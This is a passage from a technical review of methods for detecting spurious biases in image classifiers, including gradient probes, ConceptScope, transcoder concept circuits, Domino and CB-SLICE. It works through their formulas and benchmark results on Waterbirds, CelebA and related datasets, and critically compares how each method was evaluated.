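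Each column of $W_y$ is a concept, and each row of $U_y$ gives the amount of every concept in one patch. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to the activations and can't cancel each other. A patch showing a gull's wing above the sea might be represented as 0.8 of a wing concept plus 1.5 of a wave concept. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class and patches about 50 pixels wide.

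The same concepts can describe a whole image. Its coefficients are the non-negative amounts that best reproduce its activations:

$$u_y(a)=\arg\min_{u\ge 0}\;\lVert a-uW_y^{\top}\rVert_2^2$$

The search for a bias uses the classifier's mistakes. If a classifier relies on water to recognize waterbirds, the waterbirds it labels as landbirds (false negatives) will mostly appear without water, and the landbirds it labels as waterbirds (false positives) will mostly appear with it. Correcting a false negative should therefore add the water concept, and correcting a false positive should remove it. A concept for the bird itself should change less, since a waterbird on land still has a waterbird's features.

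To find out what a correction would change, the method takes one step that lowers the classifier's loss $L$ on the true label:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L(h(a),y)$$

The step adjusts the activations of one image, whereas ordinary training uses such gradients to adjust the weights. The value $d$ sets the size of the step. The method then makes the adjusted activations $a'$ non-negative and recomputes their concept coefficients.

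In a two-class task with an ordinary linear output layer, the step has a simple form. If $w_y$ and $w_o$ are the output weights of the true class and the other class, and $p_o$ is the probability that the classifier gave the other class, then

$$a'=a+d\,p_o\,(w_y-w_o)$$

Every missed waterbird thus moves in the same direction, and every landbird mistaken for a waterbird moves in the opposite direction. Vitry and colleagues set $d$ to 20,000 after finding that larger steps made the score more reliable, up to a point. A step this large probably outweighs most of the image's activations. If so, the score would be high for concepts that the output weights favour and that the missed images lacked.

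Let $I_{y,k}(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ has a positive coefficient and 0 otherwise. The method measures how often the concept appears on false negatives and disappears on false positives, and averages the two:

$$E_{FN}=\frac{1}{|FN_y|}\sum_{FN_y}\big[I_{y,k}(a')-I_{y,k}(a)\big],\qquad E_{FP}=\frac{1}{|FP_y|}\sum_{FP_y}\big[I_{y,k}(a)-I_{y,k}(a')\big]$$

$$S_{y,k}=\tfrac12\,(E_{FN}+E_{FP})$$

Suppose a classifier misses 20 waterbirds. A sea concept is active in 3 of them before the step and in 18 after it, so $E_{FN}$ is 0.75. The classifier also mistakes 30 landbirds for waterbirds, and the concept is active in 27 of these before the step and 6 after, so $E_{FP}$ is 0.70. The bias score is 0.725. A webbed-feet concept would score only 0.10 if it were active in 17 of the missed waterbirds before the step and 19 after, and in 9 of the landbirds before and 6 after.

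### The threshold and the match with known biases

Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a bias if it scores above 0.55, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with known biases. On Waterbirds, they could use outlines of the birds to measure how much of each patch was background, and concepts that scored above 0.55 had patches that were more than 80% background on average. On Colored MNIST, concepts did not reliably match colour until their scores reached about 0.7, and at 0.55 the method still flagged one or two concepts in a network trained without the colour bias. Applying the method requires no attribute labels, but they chose the threshold using datasets that had them.

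To test the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues checked whether each was active on the test images that had the spurious attribute. They used the absolute value of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two yes-or-no variables agree perfectly and 0 when they are uncorrelated.

| Dataset | Concepts flagged per network | Mean correlation, flagged concepts | Mean correlation, other concepts |
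|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.3 | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA | 3.2 | 0.163 | 0.124 |

If a concept and an attribute each appeared in half the images, a correlation of 0.389 would mean that they agreed on 69% of images, and 0.163 would mean 58%. The flagged concepts on Waterbirds therefore follow the background fairly well, though each may match only part of it, such as bamboo or shrubs. The difference between the flagged concepts and the rest was statistically significant on both datasets (p = 0.001 and 0.010), but on CelebA it is too small to identify the attribute.

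The averages include only concept-attribute pairs with a statistically significant association. This excludes little on CelebA, because the test set has almost 20,000 images, so even a correlation of 0.014 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

The method shows a user the patches that activate each concept most, and a separate image classifier suggests words for them. The words included "bamboo" and "common bamboo" for landbirds, and "wave", "sea" and "blue whale" for waterbirds. Waterbirds contains no whales, so the words are only a rough guide to the patches. Some concepts also varied between training runs, with one for autumn leaves appearing in about half of the ten runs and one for coastlines in about a fifth.

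On Colored MNIST, the method found a colour concept for most digits but never for the nines, which were grey. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treats grey as the default. If so, the network recognises a nine partly by the absence of the other colours, and a factorisation in which concepts can only add evidence cannot represent that absence.

### Suppressing the flagged concepts

A correlation doesn't show that the classifier uses a concept. To test this, Vitry and colleagues removed the flagged concepts from each test image's activations and let the classifier finish its computation. They first merged the concepts of all classes into one set, combining near-duplicates. With $B$ as the set of flagged concepts, they then computed

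$$a_{sup}=a-\sum_{k\in B}u_k(a)\,w_k,\qquad a_{new}=a_{sup}\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert a_{sup}\rVert}$$

The second formula restores the activation vector's original length, so that the classifier doesn't receive a weaker signal overall. The control experiment removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
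| Waterbirds | None | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds | Flagged | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds | Random | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | None | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA | Flagged | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA | Random | 94.1% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | None | 76.7% | 31.2% |
| Colored MNIST | Flagged | 76.4% | 23.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Random | 72.2% | 11.1% |

On Waterbirds, removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points, while removing random ones lowered it slightly. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on the flagged concepts. The evidence on CelebA is weaker. Removing the flagged concepts raised accuracy on the worst group by 10.4 points, 8.4 more than removing random ones, but that difference could easily be chance because the random results varied by 17.9 points around their average.

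The Colored MNIST figures come from the version in which the held-out images have the same bias as the training images. The flagged concepts had a mean correlation of 0.418 with colour, higher than the corresponding figure on Waterbirds, but removing them reduced performance on the worst group. Vitry and colleagues think the network's activations mix colour with digit shape, so removing one damages the other. A concept can therefore correctly identify a bias even if removing it doesn't improve the classifier.

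Suppression also leaves much of the bias in place. Methods that retrain some or all of the network using group labels reach 86.7% to 92.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, though with a larger network. But a developer can apply suppression to a deployed classifier without retraining or group labels.

### Why CelebA is only partly recovered

In Waterbirds, the bird and the background occupy different parts of the picture, so a patch can show one without the other. In the usual CelebA task, the spurious attribute is a person's sex, which has no single location in a face. The flagged concepts covered lips and facial hair, eye make-up, the hairline, hair length, and dark backgrounds, each of which is only a partial sign of sex. The dark-background concept had a correlation of 0.318 with being male, and no concept's correlation exceeded 0.4. Vitry and colleagues propose using patches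 of several sizes. CoBalT has the same difficulty. Arefin and colleagues found that it helped less on CelebA and Colored MNIST, and suggest this is because it assumes concepts occupy separate regions.

The imbalance between the groups probably contributes too. The classifier was right on 43.4% of blond men and 81.3% of its weaker class, presumably all blond people. At these rates, it would miss about 570 of the 3,056 blond people in the official validation set, but only about 100 of those missed would be men, because the set has just 182 blond men. Most of the false negatives would then be women, and what those images lack can't be a female appearance.

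This also casts doubt on the score's assumption that a false negative has the features that define its class. Vitry and colleagues reason that it wouldn't have that label otherwise, but the label doesn't guarantee that the network detected those features. If a woman's blond hair is dark or poorly lit, correcting the mistake would add the concept of blond hair itself. One concept that the method flagged for "blond" shows blond hair, and the suggested words for it include "golden thread". Vitry and colleagues interpret it as long hair because the hair in the patches is long. It could equally be a mixture of colour and length, in which case the method flagged part of the correct evidence as a bias.

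The method may be better than the low correlation suggests. The annotations record whether a person is male, but the classifier may rely on long hair or eye make-up, regardless of the person's sex. A method that correctly identified long hair would then score poorly against the annotated attribute. The improvement after suppression is consistent with this explanation but too uncertain to confirm it. Changing the length of the hair in a photograph, while keeping its colour and the face the same, would directly test whether the classifier relies on hair length.

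### ConceptScope

Gradient probes depend on errors. Choi and Lim's method, ConceptScope, counts concepts in the dataset without using errors. It also doesn't run the classifier that a developer wants to understand.

It starts with CLIP, which divides an image into 256 patches and computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch, plus one for the whole image. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each vector $z$ using a small number of active units out of 32,768:

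$$f(z)=\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}^{\top}z),\qquad \hat z=W_{dec}^{\top}f(z)$$

$$\mathcal L=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(z)\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat z$, and the second keeps most units inactive. The paper prints the second part as $\lVert z\rVert_1$, which training can't change, so the intended quantity is presumably the activity of the units. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images without their class labels.

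Many of the units had no clear meaning. Choi and Lim discarded those that were never strongly active and those that were active on too many images, which left 3,103. GPT-4o named each remaining unit from five example images, for about seven dollars in total. The names only help people read the results and are not used in the sorting that follows.

ConceptScope sorts the concepts of each class into three types:

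- Target concepts are needed to recognise the class, such as a turtle's shell.
- Context concepts accompany the class but don't define it, such as a forest behind the turtle.
- Bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually prominent in the class, such as a beach.

To separate targets from context, the method hides or isolates the patches where a concept is active. Let $x_{-c}$ be image $x$ with the patches for concept $c$ hidden, and let $x_{c}$ be the same image with only those patches visible. The score $s_y(x)$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of the name of class $y$. Over the images $X_y$ of a class, necessity $N$ measures how much the similarity drops without the concept, and sufficiency $S$ measures how much remains when the picture shows nothing else:

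$$N(c,y)=\underset{x\in X_y}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{s_y(x)}{s_y(x_{-c})},\qquad S(c,y)=\underset{x\in X_y}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{s_y(x_{c})}{s_y(x)}$$

The alignment score $A(c,y)$ is the average of necessity $N$ and sufficiency $S$. In one example from ImageNet's "freight car" class, the full image has a similarity of 0.25. Hiding the train reduces it to 0.20, and showing only the train raises it to 0.27. This gives a necessity of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, a sufficiency of 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, and an alignment score of about 1.17. Graffiti scores lower because hiding it hardly changes the similarity and showing only the graffiti reduces it.

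A concept is a target if its score is high compared with the other concepts of the class:

$$A(c,y)\ge\mu_y^{align}+\alpha\,\sigma_y^{align}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores and $\alpha$ sets how strict the test is. Across six datasets, the separation between the two types was clearest on average with $\alpha=0$, which places the boundary at the mean.

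Frequency then separates bias from other context. The strength $\tilde f_{c,y}$ of a concept is its average activity over all the images of the class. A context concept counts as a bias if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the context concepts of that class:

$$\tilde f_{c,y}\ge\mu_y^{strength}+\sigma_y^{strength}$$

This formula compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, not with the same concept in other classes. If every animal in a dataset stood on grass, ConceptScope could list grass as a bias of every class, although grass would not help a classifier tell the classes apart. Users should therefore also check how strong the concept is in other classes.

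### How reliable the learned concepts are

The counts are useful only if the units respond to what their names suggest. Choi and Lim tested this on six annotated datasets of objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. For each annotated attribute, they picked the unit that detected it best on training images, then measured that unit's F1 score on test images. For comparison, they used two captioning models to describe the images and a language model to check whether each description implied the attribute.

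| Attributes | ConceptScope | LLaVA-NeXT captions | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

ConceptScope had an average precision of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for LLaVA-NeXT, and a recall (the share of true cases detected) of 0.74, compared with 0.59. Most of this lead came from attributes that the captions left out or described too vaguely, such as blond hair that one caption called "light-colored". This supports the earlier concern that methods based on captions miss biases that the captions omit.

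The comparison gives ConceptScope an advantage, however, because ConceptScope used labelled images to choose both the unit and the cut-off for each attribute. The captioners had no labelled examples and received only a general request for a detailed description. A user looking for an unknown bias would have no such labels. The low scores for textures and emotions also show that CLIP represents these attributes poorly, and Choi and Lim recommend training a new autoencoder for medical images.

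CLIP's biases could affect the sorting too. If CLIP associates albatrosses with the sea, it might treat the sea as part of what defines an albatross. Choi and Lim tested this by pasting 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP gave the ocean images a higher average similarity to the word "albatross" (0.281) than the forest images (0.252). But the ocean concept had alignment scores of only 0.83 and 0.88 on the two backgrounds, while a seabird concept had 1.05 and 1.15, so ConceptScope still classed the ocean as context. Sorting the concepts with three CLIP models trained on different data also gave largely the same results (Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement). This makes it less likely that the sorting reflects a quirk of one training set, although all three models could share associations common on the internet.

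### New findings in ImageNet

On datasets without annotated biases, ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. In ImageNet, necklaces often appear on mannequins, bridegrooms in East Asian settings, balance beams at gymnastics competitions, and some dog breeds at dog shows. In SUN397, a collection of scenes, ice rinks are often in New York City. In Food101, burgers come with french fries.

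These associations are plausible, and a person can check them by looking at the pictures, but they are not evidence that any classifier uses the mannequin to recognise a necklace. The alignment scores use CLIP's similarities and the strengths use CLIP's features, so the results would be the same for every classifier trained on the dataset. ConceptScope can therefore score well on Precision@10 without examining a classifier.

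After finding the concepts, Choi and Lim tested classifiers in a separate experiment. They divided the test images of each ImageNet class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average, and measured the accuracy of 34 existing networks on each group. Accuracy tended to be highest when both concepts were strong, then when only the target concept was, then when only the bias concept was, and lowest when neither was. The order was the same on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. This result is consistent with the networks relying on context to some extent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of context, because images without the usual surroundings may be harder for other reasons, such as an odd camera angle. The grouping also gives developers a way to find unusual test images.

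### Concept circuits in vision transformers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) also look inside the classifier, but they focus on the connections between its concepts. They study vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and update a vector for each patch through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step passes information between patches, and a small network called an MLP processes each patch's vector separately.

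They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. For layer $l$ with MLP input $x^l$ and output $y^l$, it computes

$$z^l=\phi(W_{enc}^l x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'=1}^{l}W_{dec}^{l'\to l}z^{l'}$$

The function $\phi$ keeps most units at zero, and each unit that remains active ideally stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a combination of concepts, whereas the transcoder reproduces the computation that leads from one vector to the next. Its weights therefore connect early concepts, such as colours, to later ones, such as a school bus. The influence of a source concept $s$ on a later concept $t$ is

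$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle\sum_{l\in L_{st}}W_{dec}^{s,l},\;W_{enc}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

where $L_{st}$ is the set of layers between them. Anyone with a trained transcoder can compute this without running an image through the network.

A large weight can be misleading, because thousands of concepts share the same vector space and some overlap by accident. Chen, Li and Peng therefore multiply the weight by the share of cases in which both concepts are active:

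$$\hat w_{s\to t}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1(a_s>0)\,\mathbb 1(a_t>0)\big]\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activities of the two concepts. A concept with a weight of 4 that is active with the target in 2% of cases gets 0.08, while one with a weight of 1 that is active with it in 60% gets 0.6.

To look for a bias, the method finds the concept that most influences a class's score, the target concept, and compares it with all the earlier concepts that feed into it. It labels an earlier concept spurious if it has a high weight but is rarely active together with the target on images of the class, causal if it has a high weight and is often active with the target, and non-discriminative if it is often active with the target but has a low weight.

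In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the waterbird images show water. A classifier that relied on water would also give it a high weight, so the test would label water as causal. The test works only on images in which the spurious link is weaker than it was in training. Chen, Li and Peng try to weaken the link by combining images from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome. This won't help with links found in photographs everywhere, such as the one between ducks and water.

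The other difficulty is that the test looks for a large weight between concepts that rarely occur together, which is also how the accidental overlap that the correction is meant to remove appears. The paper uses "global weights" for the values both before and after the correction. If the test uses the uncorrected weights, it may flag some concepts only because of accidental overlap. If it uses the corrected ones, a rare concept needs an exceptionally large weight for the test to flag it.

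The published results of the search cover two classes. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". An earlier study had also found both. ConceptScope also lists graffiti in the freight car class, but as one of its more common context concepts. Both findings can be true because graffiti could be common compared with other context and still be absent from most pictures of freight cars. The two examples show that the search can succeed, but they don't measure how often it misses biases or raises false alarms.

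Chen, Li and Peng provide more evidence that the weights reflect what the network uses. For 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the activity of the ten most heavily weighted concepts with its average value, which should lower accuracy if the network relies on those concepts.

| Concepts replaced | CLIP | DINO | Transformer trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
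| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Highest uncorrected weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Highest corrected weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

DINO is a transformer trained without labels. The corrected weights identified the most important concepts in all three networks. Uncorrected weights did much worse, which is another reason to doubt a search that relies on them. The experiment also can't distinguish spurious concepts from legitimate ones, since removing a heavily weighted legitimate concept, such as a wheel, should lower accuracy too.

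A final test on Waterbirds used a simple classifier on top of CLIP. Chen, Li and Peng found the concepts that were influential on training images with water and those influential on images with land. They assumed that concepts in both sets describe birds and removed the effect of all the others. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing random concepts instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%. SpLiCE breaks CLIP's embeddings into named concepts. After a person removed words such as "bamboo" and "forest" from it, accuracy on waterbirds on land was 60%.

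This tests repair rather than discovery, because the procedure starts by separating the images by background, which requires knowing the bias. The results also omit landbirds on water. Removing the concepts may have raised or lowered accuracy on that group, so the worst-group accuracy after the repair may not be 71%.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Misclassified images | Access to the classifier |
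|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient probes | Class of each held-out image | Required | Activations and gradients near the output |
| ConceptScope | Class of each image in the dataset | Not needed | None |
| Concept circuits | Images known to show the class | Not needed | Internal values at every layer of a vision transformer |

Gradient probes get little signal from an accurate classifier. For such classifiers, Vitry and colleagues suggest using stress tests or images from a different source. On Colored MNIST, using held-out images with colours assigned differently raised the flagged concepts' mean correlation with the bias from 0.418 to 0.479. The new images must still contain the spurious attribute, because the factorisation can't form a water concept, for example, from pictures without water.

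ConceptScope is the only one of these methods that a developer can use before training a classifier, while it is still possible to collect different images. It can't help someone who has a trained classifier but not its training data. Concept circuits work without that data if other images of the class are available, but they require training a transcoder for each network. Chen, Li and Peng trained theirs on 250 million patch vectors, about one pass through ImageNet for a network with 196 patches per image. The transcoder also approximates only the MLPs and captures attention indirectly, so the circuit may not show a bias that depends on how the network combines information from different patches.

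## How the methods compare on the same biases

Choi and Lim compared a concept-based method with earlier methods on known biases, and Konforti and colleagues did the same for another concept-based method. Domino, which clusters CLIP embeddings together with labels and predictions, is the only method in both comparisons. Its scores differ too much between the two comparisons to be used to rank the concept-based methods against each other.

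### Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++

Choi and Lim measured Precision@10, the share of correct images among a slice's ten most typical members. The percentages above the NICO++ columns give the strength of the correlation in the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, 75% | NICO++, 90% | NICO++, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
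| ViG-Bias (FACTS with masked images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ConceptScope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Three methods have perfect scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, so those datasets can't be used to rank them. On NICO++, ConceptScope leads ViG-Bias by 6 to 13 points. ConceptScope's scores varied little across four separately trained autoencoders, with a standard deviation below 0.02.

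Choi and Lim ran only their own method and took the other scores from Marani and colleagues, using the same data split. Yenamandra and colleagues had earlier published scores that are close to Marani's on NICO++ (0.56, 0.60 and 0.62 for FACTS) but differ by up to 0.1 on the other datasets. They reported 1.0 for Domino on Waterbirds and 0.9 for FACTS on CelebA. CelebA has a single ground-truth slice, blond men, so in any one run a single photograph changes the score by 0.1, the difference between 0.9 and a perfect score.

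Methods outside the table also do well on Waterbirds. Failure Directions, which trains one boundary per class between correct and incorrect predictions, scored 0.9 there and 0.7 on CelebA. Bias-to-Text, which extracts keywords from captions, scored 0.92 on Waterbirds and 0.64 on CelebA, and masking raised these scores to 0.97 and 0.70. Marani and colleagues did not run Bias-to-Text on NICO++ because its keywords reflect only the dominant spurious feature of each class.

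### CB-SLICE and its rivals

Konforti and colleagues also report matched group frequency (MGF), the purity of the whole matched slice. They ran the earlier methods on an ordinary network and on two concept bottleneck models, but CB-SLICE works only on the bottleneck models. Each cell below gives Precision@10 and then MGF, both averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Classifier | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
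|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.25 | n/a |
| Waterbirds | Sequential bottleneck | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| Waterbirds | Joint bottleneck | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.58 | n/a |
| CelebA | Sequential bottleneck | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
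| CelebA | Joint bottleneck | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | Ordinary | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.34 | n/a |
| MetaShift | Sequential bottleneck | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MetaShift | Joint bottleneck | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |

CB-SLICE's lead was widest on MNIST-Sum, the artificial set of digit pairs. It scored 0.95 and 0.90 with sequential training, and 1.00 and 0.95 with joint training. HiBug2, the best of the other methods, scored 0.50 and 0.56 with both, and Domino's Precision@10 was 0.44 and 0.41. Spotlight and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, never exceeded a Precision@10 of 0.25 on any dataset.

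CB-SLICE has the highest MGF wherever it applies, but its lead in Precision@10 is less certain. With sequential training, GEORGE matches it on MetaShift, and CB-SLICE's 0.06 lead over Domino on Waterbirds is smaller than the 0.07 standard deviation of its own score between runs.

### Why Domino's scores disagree

Domino has scored 1.0, 0.90 and, in the table above, between 0.53 and 0.72 on Waterbirds. The CelebA scores also differ, but they come from different tasks. Yenamandra and colleagues used a classifier for blond hair with one true slice, while Konforti and colleagues used a classifier for sex with two true slices.

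For Waterbirds, the task is the same but almost everything else differs:

| | Yenamandra and colleagues | Konforti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Official test set, 5,794 | Resampled validation set, 3,696 |
| Share that conflict with the bias | 50% | 5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 44 |
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18, ordinary or bottleneck |
| Number of slices | 36 per class for FACTS | 4 for Domino, 10 for CB-SLICE |

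The composition of the images probably matters most. Suppose a method ignored the pictures and returned random sets of ten from each class. The best match for each true slice would, on average, give these scores:

| Random sets per class | Official test set | Resampled set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 36 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A score of 0.90 on the official test set is only modestly better than guessing with 36 slices per class. Domino's score of 0.53 on the resampled set is much lower, but it is far above chance.

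Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because Domino also scored about 0.9 on the usual CelebA task, where only about 6% of the blond people are men. But the CelebA test set has 180 blond men, four times the number of waterbirds on land in the resampled set, so it has more images to fill a top ten.

The small number of slices also put Domino at a disadvantage. Konforti and colleagues used the Silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, to choose a number from 2 to 20. For Domino on Waterbirds, they got four slices for every network, whereas Domino's developers used 25. With four slices, the average slice has 924 images. A slice of that size would have a purity of 0.17 if it contained all 155 landbirds on water, and 0.05 if it contained all 44 waterbirds on land. Domino was therefore almost certain to get a low MGF unless one of the four slices happened to be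 small.

The choice of network has a smaller but visible effect. Domino uses the same CLIP embeddings whichever classifier it examines, so on a given set of images its scores can vary only because of the classifier's predictions, the choice of slices or chance. On the resampled set, the published accuracies imply 37 mistakes on bias-conflicting images for the ordinary network, 46 for the joint bottleneck model and 51 for the sequential one. Domino scored 0.53, 0.62 and 0.72 respectively, so it did better when it had more mistakes to work from. This pattern did not hold on MetaShift, where the sequential model made more such mistakes than the ordinary network but Domino's score fell from 0.75 to 0.70, perhaps because the number of slices, chosen by Silhouette score, also fell from 14 to 6. Replacing ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121 on Waterbirds lowered Domino's scores by between 0.06 and 0.21.

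Running Domino on the resampled images with 25 or more slices would show how much of the disagreement comes from the slice count. Until that is done, neither 1.0 nor 0.53 should be taken as Domino's definitive score on Waterbirds.

### How much comes from clustering only mistakes

CB-SLICE discards every image that the classifier got right. Konforti and colleagues think this helps it, which implies that the other methods clustered all the held-out images. K-means must have done so, because its MGF on Waterbirds was only 0.03 with both bottleneck models, and the true slices average 2.7% of the full set but more than 20% of the mistakes.

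The published accuracies and group sizes are enough to estimate the MGF of a simple baseline that uses no concepts. The baseline sorts the misclassified images by true class, so that the missed waterbirds form one slice and the missed landbirds another. With the sequential model on Waterbirds, about 28 of the 31 missed landbirds are over water, but only 23 of the 84 missed waterbirds are over land, so the MGF would be (0.90 + 0.27) / 2, or 0.59. The table compares this baseline with the published MGF scores.

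| Dataset and bottleneck model | Mistakes sorted by class | Domino | GEORGE | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, sequential | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Waterbirds, joint | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| MetaShift, sequential | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| MetaShift, joint | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum, sequential | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| MNIST-Sum, joint | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

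Sorting the mistakes by class beats Domino in every row, and on Waterbirds it accounts for more than half of CB-SLICE's lead over Domino. Domino's clustering also did worse than a similar grouping in the Domino paper's tests on correlation slices.

Even the remaining gap may not be due to concepts. CB-SLICE divides the mistakes into many small slices, and some will be purer than average by luck. By a rough calculation, splitting the sorted mistakes at random into as many slices as CB-SLICE used would give an MGF of about 0.70 on Waterbirds with sequential training and nearly 0.9 on MetaShift with joint training. CB-SLICE itself scored 0.70 and 0.86.

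On MNIST-Sum, the same calculation gives a result well below CB-SLICE's, and CelebA also gives better evidence for the method. With the sequential model, only about 13% of the misclassified men are blond, so sorting by class would leave them mixed in with the other men. CB-SLICE's Precision@10 of 0.92 is an average over two true slices. Even if its top ten for the women was perfect, at least 84% of its top ten for blond men must have been correct, far more than the 13% or so expected from picking misclassified men at random.

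Fitting Domino and GEORGE to the mistakes alone would be a fairer test. Domino's clustering would still run, but the step that decides which clusters to return would have to change, because it uses the difference between labels and predictions.

### How much comes from the concept labels

CB-SLICE's concept list contains the labels that define the ground-truth slices, such as the backgrounds on Waterbirds. Its bottleneck model learns to predict these labels, and its clustering step rewards slices whose members have the same true values for them. Konforti and colleagues also chose CB-SLICE's number of slices by how well slice membership predicted the concepts. For the competing methods, they chose it by Silhouette score, which requires no concept labels.

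Someone with these concept labels could find the known biases without a clustering method. Waterbirds has 116 concepts and two classes, so a table of 232 accuracies would cover every class-concept pair. The low accuracy for waterbirds in forests would stand out, provided the user looked at groups of a reasonable size. Domino and GEORGE had no such table, so they had to separate the backgrounds using unlabelled features.

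Concept labels may also have indirectly helped GEORGE, a competing method that clusters the classifier's own features. On MetaShift, GEORGE's MGF rose from 0.26 with the ordinary network to 0.69 and 0.72 with the bottleneck models, which had learned to predict "indoor" and "outdoor". Some of the benefit of concepts may therefore come from training the classifier on them, which could help other slicing methods too. On Waterbirds, however, GEORGE did worse with the bottleneck models than with the ordinary network.

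HiBug2 normally gets its attribute tags from a language model, but Konforti and colleagues gave it the true concept labels, so comparing it with CB-SLICE partly controls for access to those labels. HiBug2 still scored well below CB-SLICE everywhere, which is evidence that the labels alone don't explain CB-SLICE's lead.

Another change also weakens the evidence. HiBug2 searched combinations of up to three concepts across all images together instead of within each class. The stated reason is that slices within a class would be too small for Precision@10. That is true of many combinations, but not of the ones that matter here. The 44 waterbirds on land have only two kinds of background, forest and bamboo forest, so at least 22 of them share a background. MetaShift has 50 cats outdoors, and CelebA has 182 blond men. A search within each class could have returned all of these groups with perfect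 purity. When all classes are searched together, "forest" selects mostly landbirds, and HiBug2 has to find a combination of bird features that happens to pick out waterbirds.

On MNIST-Sum the concepts determine the class, so this handicap does not apply. Both true slices can be described exactly with at most three concepts, as "1 on the left, 1 on the right, not red" and "2 on the left, 2 on the right". With correct labels, an exhaustive search should find both, but HiBug2's MGF was only about 0.55. It would score roughly that if it isolated the (2,2) pairs perfectly but returned the (1,1) pairs without separating out the red ones, since only 10% of the (1,1) pairs are not red. If so, the low score comes from how the search handled an absent concept, not from a general weakness of searching through labels.

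HiBug2 also has no natural way to rank the images in a slice, because they all have the same tags, whereas CB-SLICE and Domino can put the most typical images first. HiBug2's top ten images are therefore close to an arbitrary sample of the slice, which would explain why its Precision@10 and MGF are nearly equal in most rows.

### Retrieving images by concept

ConceptScope leads on NICO++ for a different reason. The other methods in that comparison use a classifier's output to group images, whereas ConceptScope finds the bias concepts of each class in the training data and uses them to retrieve images of the other classes. For waterbirds, it takes a concept that is unusually common among landbirds, such as bamboo forest, and returns the ten waterbird images in the test set that activate it most.

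The score then measures how well the concept detects a background, and no classifier's errors affect it. Half of the waterbirds in the official Waterbirds test set are on land, and ConceptScope is scored only on the ten waterbird images where the forest concept is strongest.

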